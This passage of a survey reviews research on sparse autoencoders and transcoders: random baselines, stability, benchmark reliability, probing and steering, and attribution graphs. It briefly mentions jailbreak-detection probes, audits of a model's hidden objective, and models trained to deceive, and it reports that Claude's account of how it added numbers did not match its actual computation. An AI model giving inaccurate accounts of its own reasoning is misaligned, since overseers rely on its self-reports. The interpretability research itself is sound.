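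The Soft-Frozen Decoder has even more freedom. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction of length 1 to have a learned component of length up to 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a latent can align much more closely with a real feature than it would by chance. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which limits the learned component to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely frozen directions, it was about 0.55. Editing seems to need only a small amount of learning in the decoder.

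If an SAE with nearly random directions can get a good score on these metrics, a good score doesn't show that a trained SAE has found the model's features. The trained SAE may still have found them, and Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a more demanding causal test by Makelov and colleagues, which did distinguish trained dictionaries from one with a frozen decoder. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and tested whether changing a few latents could control the answer. The test covers only this narrow task.

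### SAEs on untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they replaced the weights in each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK SAEs on the original and randomised models and scored automatic labels for 100 latents from each SAE.

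In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, labels for the random network scored about as well as labels for the trained one, and several reconstruction measures were also similar. The smallest models showed a clearer gap, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. Label scores then dropped almost to chance.

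That control suggests why a random network can yield good labels. The network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into a similar vector each time. If its input is already a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLP layers make their inputs look sparser. An SAE trained on such a network can therefore find a latent that is correctly labeled "river", but the label describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

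Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The average label score did not reflect this difference.

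### Training the same SAE again

If latents were the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose tested this and found that only about 30% of latents were shared between runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that the share is often under 50%.

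Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between runs, perhaps partly because they also compared the encoders.

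On text the SAEs had not trained on, the researchers removed either some stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones firing less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words, and the term "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

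Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, the space they spanned as a group did, so they were not simply noise. This is possible because different sets of axes can span the same space. For instance, three perpendicular axes can be rotated so that one new axis has a similarity of only 0.58 with each of the old ones. The 0.7 rule would count that axis as having no match, even though the three new axes together span the same space as the old ones.

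To test whether such ambiguity could produce the pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Such ambiguity can therefore cause instability, but the researchers say it may not explain every unstable latent in GPT-2. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective size of about 60% of the stream's dimensions, so we should expect some overlap between runs anyway.

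Checking whether latents recur when SAE training is repeated is one answer to Heap and colleagues. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, a difference that labels alone would not have shown because they could still score well.

Stability across runs is weak evidence that the features are the model's own, though. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so an SAE could make the same mistake each time. The designs also rank differently on stability and on recovery. TopK was the best at recovering artificial features, but it and BatchTopK had the most unstable latents on GPT-2. The older ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, but at similar sparsity it explained 83% of the variance, compared with TopK's 89%.

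Longer training helps up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder both matched the same reference latent with a similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the shared portion was 2% with 5 million activations, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 25 million. Looser matching can mislead. At medium similarity, one latent for medical topics was paired with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

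Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge on the same features as data grows. One condition is that the dictionary with the lowest loss is unique, apart from the order of its latents. If rotated versions of a dictionary have equally low loss, more data won't determine which one an SAE learns, which may be why the instability in GPT-2 persisted.

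### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers usually compare SAE designs on SAEBench, a suite that includes sparse probing, causal editing and label scores. Chanin audited six of its metrics by scoring the same SAE repeatedly, following SAEs through training, and testing SAEs on artificial data with known features.

Two metrics were poor measures of SAE quality. Spurious correlation removal ablates a few latents to remove a bias from a classifier, such as treating all doctors as men. Targeted probe perturbation ablates latents linked to one class, such as a profession, and tests whether only the classifier for that class loses accuracy. When the tests ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation had essentially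 no correlation with true quality at its standard setting.

Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, but its scores clustered near the maximum. With 16 latents per probe, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable metric in the audit. Chanin could not check label scores or causal editing this way, because artificial features have no meaning that words could describe.

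Small design changes were especially hard to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Many published improvements to SAEs are design changes of about this size.

Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 in probing score between the trained SAE and the best frozen one. In the audit, Chanin estimates that two single-run scores for an SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which lowers that threshold somewhat, but their test could still easily miss a real advantage for the trained SAE.

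## What sparse features are good for

Another way to judge an SAE is to test whether its latents help with a practical task, and whether a simpler method works just as well. Simpler methods have mostly beaten SAEs at detecting known concepts and at steering models towards them. SAEs look more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, though simpler methods have often caught up there too.

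### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they averaged each latent's value over the "yes" texts and over the "no" texts, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most, and trained a classifier on those. They compared this probe with five methods that use the raw activation, including logistic regression (the standard probe) and small neural networks.

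Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. They measured the chosen method's performance on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. This avoided the bias towards SAEs that would come from trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance.

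SAE probes were no better on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one label rare, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. They had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has less room to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

They also did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random text with the phrase above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent does not fire on the French phrase. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

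An earlier Anthropic experiment had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they read only the last token. The researchers then improved the ordinary probe too, by letting it learn which tokens to attend to, and the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs".

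In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on one safety task, detecting harmful user requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The test set came from different sources than the training data and used jailbreaks the probes had not seen. An ordinary probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the test set. A probe using the best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the test set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

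Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction, before anyone chose any latents. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction instead of the real activation, its AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set, because the SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for new cases.

These results help explain why the team gave SAE research lower priority, as it mentioned when it announced Gemma Scope 2. It turned instead to subjects such as models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues write that the probing result alone would not have made them change course. They also cite other groups' failures with steering and with removing knowledge from models, and known flaws such as absorption. The few successes mostly involved niche tasks, and Smith and colleagues argue that compelling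 uses should be easier to find if SAEs are a big step forward. They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a question about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap means the SAE did not find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE missed it. Marks's objection limits what the test can show about the model's own features, but the ordinary probe is still the better detector and needs less compute.

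### Changing one feature and nothing else

To steer with an SAE, researchers have to change a latent without disturbing the rest of the activation. Let h be the activation, D the decoder matrix, b the decoder's bias, and e the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct:

h = b + Dz + e

The obvious edit is to change the latents from z to z′, decode them, and put b + Dz′ in place of h. But this also deletes e, so if the model then behaves differently, the cause could be the edited latent or the missing error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back:

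h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose that h is (2, 1), the bias is zero, and the only active latent has direction (1, 0) and strength 1.5. The reconstruction is then (1.5, 0) and the error is (0.5, 1). If a researcher switches the latent off and replaces the whole activation with the new reconstruction, the model receives (0, 0) and loses the second number, which has nothing to do with the latent. The error-preserving edit keeps the error and gives (0.5, 1). If the researcher changes no latents, the error-preserving edit returns the original (2, 1), while replacement returns (1.5, 0).

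When only one latent changes, D(z′ − z) is a multiple of that latent's decoder direction, so the edit is the same as adding a steering vector. Even when the edit keeps the reconstruction error, a very large change can produce an activation that never occurs in normal use.

### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods of detection and steering on 500 concepts, which they took from the automatic labels of SAE latents for Gemma 2. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while a method pushed it towards a concept. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

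score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A response that repeats the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
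| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes almost no computation, and it beat the SAE at both tasks. Wu and colleagues steered by adding the latent's decoder direction directly to the activation, so reconstruction error does not explain the SAE's low steering score.

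Labels explain more of the shortfall, at least for detection. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a good detector under some other label. However, a classifier that only counted the words in the text did almost as well, scoring 0.914. The latents chosen this way were no better for steering. Similarly, the ordinary probe had one of the best detection scores but one of the worst steering scores.

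Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels are often shallow and that this partly explains the SAE's poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up by labelling latents with the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent gets the tag "baseball", for example, if it fires often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They filtered out latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, the SAE then steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

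That comparison probably favors the SAE. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and prompting scored higher on the simpler Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too. The stronger result is that tags based only on where a latent fires were good at predicting what it would make the model write about, since removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

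Steering can beat prompting at controlling which language a model replies in. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this with the same 70 questions in 32 languages. The score, out of 100, combines how often the reply is in the target language with how relevant it is. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lamsiyah and colleagues report scores of 84.5 for difference in means applied directly to the residual stream, 67.7 for an English prompt, and 42.3 for difference in means applied to SAE latents.

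They caution against blaming the SAE for the whole gap. The direct method worked at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25, and SAEs were available for only five layers. Reconstruction error does not simply explain the gap, because the SAE edit added the error back. The benchmark shows that the direct method, with the settings its researchers chose, controls language better, but not that SAE latents represent language badly.

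SAEs with more interpretable latents are somewhat more likely to be better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks 90 SAEs on both qualities and finds modest agreement between the rankings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 possible pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Someone who needs an SAE for steering would therefore learn a little from its interpretability score, but would still have to test it.

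### Discovering what nobody specified

*Position* argues that these negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept. Unlike a probe, an SAE can be trained without labelled examples of a concept, so it can reveal concepts that nobody had named, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or an unknown predictor of a health outcome. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with an ordinary probe or a direct steering vector if the target is known, and considering an SAE if the same dictionary can be used for many different questions.

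Smith and colleagues had a similar experience during their own negative study. While looking for the latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless requests were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The cleaner data also helped the ordinary probe, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE.

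In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a latent that often fired on sentences labelled grammatical, many of which were actually ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. Using a latent for full stops, they also found that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end with a full stop.

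The researchers also found both problems with an ordinary probe. They found the full-stop problem by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it was most active on punctuation. The grammar latent was still more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than the probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the other sentences. An SAE can also offer several separate clues, while a probe combines everything that predicts the label into one direction.

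Safety researchers hope to make more serious discoveries by auditing models. In one exercise, auditors had to work out a model's hidden objective. SAE-based techniques initially looked best, but Marks, who worked on the exercise, says that searching the training data by meaning (semantic search) also proved to be a good baseline. He concludes that it is easier than he had thought to understand a model's training data without looking inside the model. Auditors without access to the training data could not use this method, and the exercise does not show how much an SAE would help them.

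Marks also sees a use for SAEs when researchers know what is wrong but lack the data to isolate it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, partly by relying on gender. A person can read the labels of the latents that the classifier uses and switch off those related to gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Here, too, a simple baseline of deleting gendered words from the biographies does well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method would work on harder cases, though few other techniques could even be tried on them.

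Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE latents to build an inspectable detector of AI-written text. They trained a simple classifier on latents from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, keeping only those whose labels predicted their activity well. On familiar kinds of text, the best general-purpose classifier of this kind scored an F1 of 91, compared with 98 for a version of Gemma that the researchers fine-tuned as a detector. On the hardest set of unfamiliar texts, the SAE classifier scored 92 and the fine-tuned model scored 75.

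The main results do not include an ordinary probe on the same activations, so the advantage may come from leaving Gemma's weights unchanged rather than from the sparse features. Some evidence for this is that when Dugan and colleagues built the classifier on the fine-tuned model's activations, it generalised about as badly as that model did.

The readable labels were most useful on a dataset of peer reviews, where they suggested why every trained detector was almost perfect. One latent, which responds to double colons after bold headings, was active in more than 54,000 reviews written by GPT-4o but only 11 written by people. A detector that relies on this pattern could fail if someone changes the formatting.

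To test whether the labels describe what the detector uses, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite documents to remove only the property a label names. They compared the effect on the detector's score with the latent's calculated contribution. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. This is evidence about the detector's decisions, not about how Gemma processes text. In an informal check, about half of the labels examined were broader than the latents they described.

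Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that explain why Gemma 3 gets multiple-choice questions wrong. Latents predicted whether an answer was wrong with an average AUC of 0.715 across eight datasets. A latent can predict errors for uninteresting reasons, so the researchers ranked the latents by how strongly their activity depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and general properties of the text. They rejected those in the top fifth on any measure.

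Of the features chosen by HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers, 95.5% failed the same screen. The screen is strict enough that about 59% of all latents would fail it if the four rankings were independent. HalluSAE's features predicted errors with an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for randomly chosen active latents, so the method's selection added very little.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then edited 55 latents that had passed the screen, one at a time, using the error-preserving formula. When the model had initially been wrong, 0.189% of the edits applied to the question or the answer options corrected its answer, compared with 0.058% for random active latents. The difference is statistically reliable, but the latents are no use for fixing mistakes, because 41,280 edits in total corrected only 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong.

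## Tracing computation from feature to feature

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but does not show what produced them. Suppose an SAE on an early layer has a latent for Dallas, an SAE several layers later has a latent for Texas, and both latents are active on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The two SAEs do not show whether the Dallas latent activated the Texas latent, or whether the model used either one to arrive at "Austin".

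The MLPs between two SAE latents make it hard to compute how one affects the other. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that an SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing every neuron produces a circuit too large to read. Measuring only the overall effect on one prompt does not show which part of that effect would carry over to other prompts.

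### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It has more latents than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active on each token.

When transcoder latents replace the neurons, the link between two latents is a single number that stays the same for every prompt. Suppose a latent in layer 3 writes the direction (0.5, 1) to the residual stream and a latent in layer 6 has the encoder row (2, 1). The link is the dot product of these two vectors, 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the earlier latent has strength 3 on a particular prompt, it adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the later one's input. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* compared transcoders with SAEs on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that transcoders were at least as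 sparse, faithful and interpretable.

### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Training a separate transcoder for each layer produces long chains of near-duplicate latents. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), one path for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" ran through seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents. This repetition may be useful to the model. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a piece of information becomes a smaller share of the stream unless later layers amplify it.

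Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

where a₁ is the list of latents that read from layer 1, and W₁→₃ holds the directions they write to layer 3. A single early latent can now do the work of the whole Copenhagen chain.

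The team trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers had excluded any on which the original was more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The paper concludes from this match that bad transcoders do not explain why it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model, but two models can agree on the next token and still compute it differently.

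### Building a graph for one prompt

Errors accumulate in the replacement model because each layer's errors distort the input to the next. To remove them when studying a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and add back whatever the transcoder missed, called the error term, much as error-preserving steering does with an SAE. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weight each head gives to each earlier token) and the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream. The local replacement model then behaves exactly like the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the latents describe the model's own computation, because the researchers forced it.

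The only nonlinear step left is each latent's threshold, so the direct effect of a source s on a later latent t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of the source, and w(s→t) is the total weight of all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position, the error terms and the likely next tokens. A latent's input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, the Texas latent might get 4 from a Dallas latent, 1.5 from a latent for "state" and −0.5 from an error term, for a total of 5.

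The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. To measure each node's influence on the output, they ignore the signs of the edge weights, rescale the weights into each node to sum to 1, multiply the weights along each path from the node to the output, and add the results. If A supplies half of B's input, and the output gets 0.4 of its input from B and 0.1 directly from A, then A's influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges. People then label the remaining nodes and group latents with similar roles by hand.

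Training the CLT takes more computing power than any other step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for the small open model Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for the 9B version. Anthropic has open-sourced its graph-building library. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a set of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations.

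### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues made a graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. Addition is unusually easy to study, because researchers can record a latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 instead of guessing its meaning from examples. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe two main paths that run side by side:

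- **Rough size.** Latents for numbers of about the right size feed a latent for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a latent for that pair of endings, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of intermediate precision. Together the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

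The latents in the middle of each path work like entries in a memorised addition table, and the model needs them. A latent's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 must have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If both inputs in the first pair exceed the latent's threshold, at least one in the second pair does too. So no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers without also firing on a wrong sum.

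When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same latents as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

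The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of latents in the original model. Reversing the latents for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the latents for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The paths seem to be separate, but the graph does not predict exactly what happens when one is disrupted.

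The latent for 6 plus 9 is also active outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced this latent with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a different account of addition in three other models. They found that these models represent numbers along a helix and proposed that the models add by combining two helices, a method called the "Clock" algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, since a helix also encodes both size and repeating patterns such as the last digit. But some of the latents they found, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not correspond to repeating patterns.

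### Testing the graphs against the original model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model, and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern that circuits found this way may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions. They instead extract circuits by pruning models trained to have few connections.

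Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs for 20 prompts by ablating each latent in the original model. The effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with their influence in the graphs. Some of this agreement is automatic because, with attention frozen, a change to one latent reaches the latents it feeds directly through the same fixed weights that the graph uses. Checking whether the effects continue beyond those latents is a more demanding test. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should also weaken C.

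The results were worse when the researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably in later layers. Larger dictionaries did not fix this. The case studies were also lenient tests, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of latents at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

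Changing latents and observing how the original model's answers change gives better evidence. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, though their graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

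*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. In a toy model with a known circuit, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. Sparsity encourages this. Suppose layer 1 computes "A and B", and layer 2 combines the result with C. When A, B and C are all true, a faithful transcoder needs two active latents, one per layer. A CLT can instead use a single layer-1 latent that detects all three and writes the correct output to both layers, and another for cases where only A and B are true. It reproduces every output with fewer active latents, but the graph shows one step where the model took two.

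Something similar may happen in real models. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, which the CLT's shorter graph left out. If this reinforcement also happens in the model itself, the CLT's graph, though easier to read, is less accurate than the transcoders' graph.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open single-layer transcoders. Many latents were near-copies of individual MLP neurons, with both encoder and decoder closely aligned to the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these near-copies accounted for 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of all latent activity.

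They then compared each transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a table of how much a tiny change in each input changes each output, so two layers can give similar outputs and still have different Jacobians. In a late-middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The near-copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. The near-copies also made up about half or more of the latents that recurred when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

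Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders imitated the model better than a small set of strongly active neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result, but after they added one trained linear map to the neurons' combined output, the neurons matched the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. This result weakens the case for transcoders, which are meant to improve on neurons with mixed meanings. It also fits Arora and colleagues' finding that ordinary neurons can form compact circuits. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, which suggests that some of what they reconstruct has little effect on predictions.

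The other latents may still be meaningful. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the phrase, compared with almost none for the best neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents these phrases as separate features. Their Jacobian test covers only tiny changes, and they studied only two CLTs. In those two, latents that relied more on writing to later layers tended to resemble neurons less.

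If ablating a single latent changes nothing, that is weak evidence against the latent's place in a graph. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that CLTs are so redundant that ablating one latent usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when ablated alone.

### What a graph leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model computes. Interpreting each graph also takes considerable human effort.

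Tracing sometimes fails because error terms hide the computation. An error term feeds into later nodes, but the graph does not show what produced it. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

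Attention causes a different kind of gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly shows information moving from the earlier "Sally" to the end of the text. The model attends to the earlier "Sally" because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph omits this reason, since the matching happens in the attention pattern, which the method treats as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

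Graphs also normally include only active latents, although the absence of a latent can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for familiar people and things suppress latents for being unable to answer. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers need to know why the latents for being unable to answer were off, so they have to compare prompts or add those latents to the graph themselves.

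Feature splitting adds to the work of tracing computation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A single step in a simplified diagram may therefore involve different latents on different prompts.

### Interference between weights

A description that held for every prompt would be more useful than thousands of separate graphs. Transcoders seem to provide one, because part of the connection between two latents does not depend on the prompt. This part is called a virtual weight, and it was 2 in the example with layers 3 and 6. For a CLT, researchers add up the directions the earlier latent writes to the stream before the later latent reads from it, then multiply the total by the later latent's encoder row as before.

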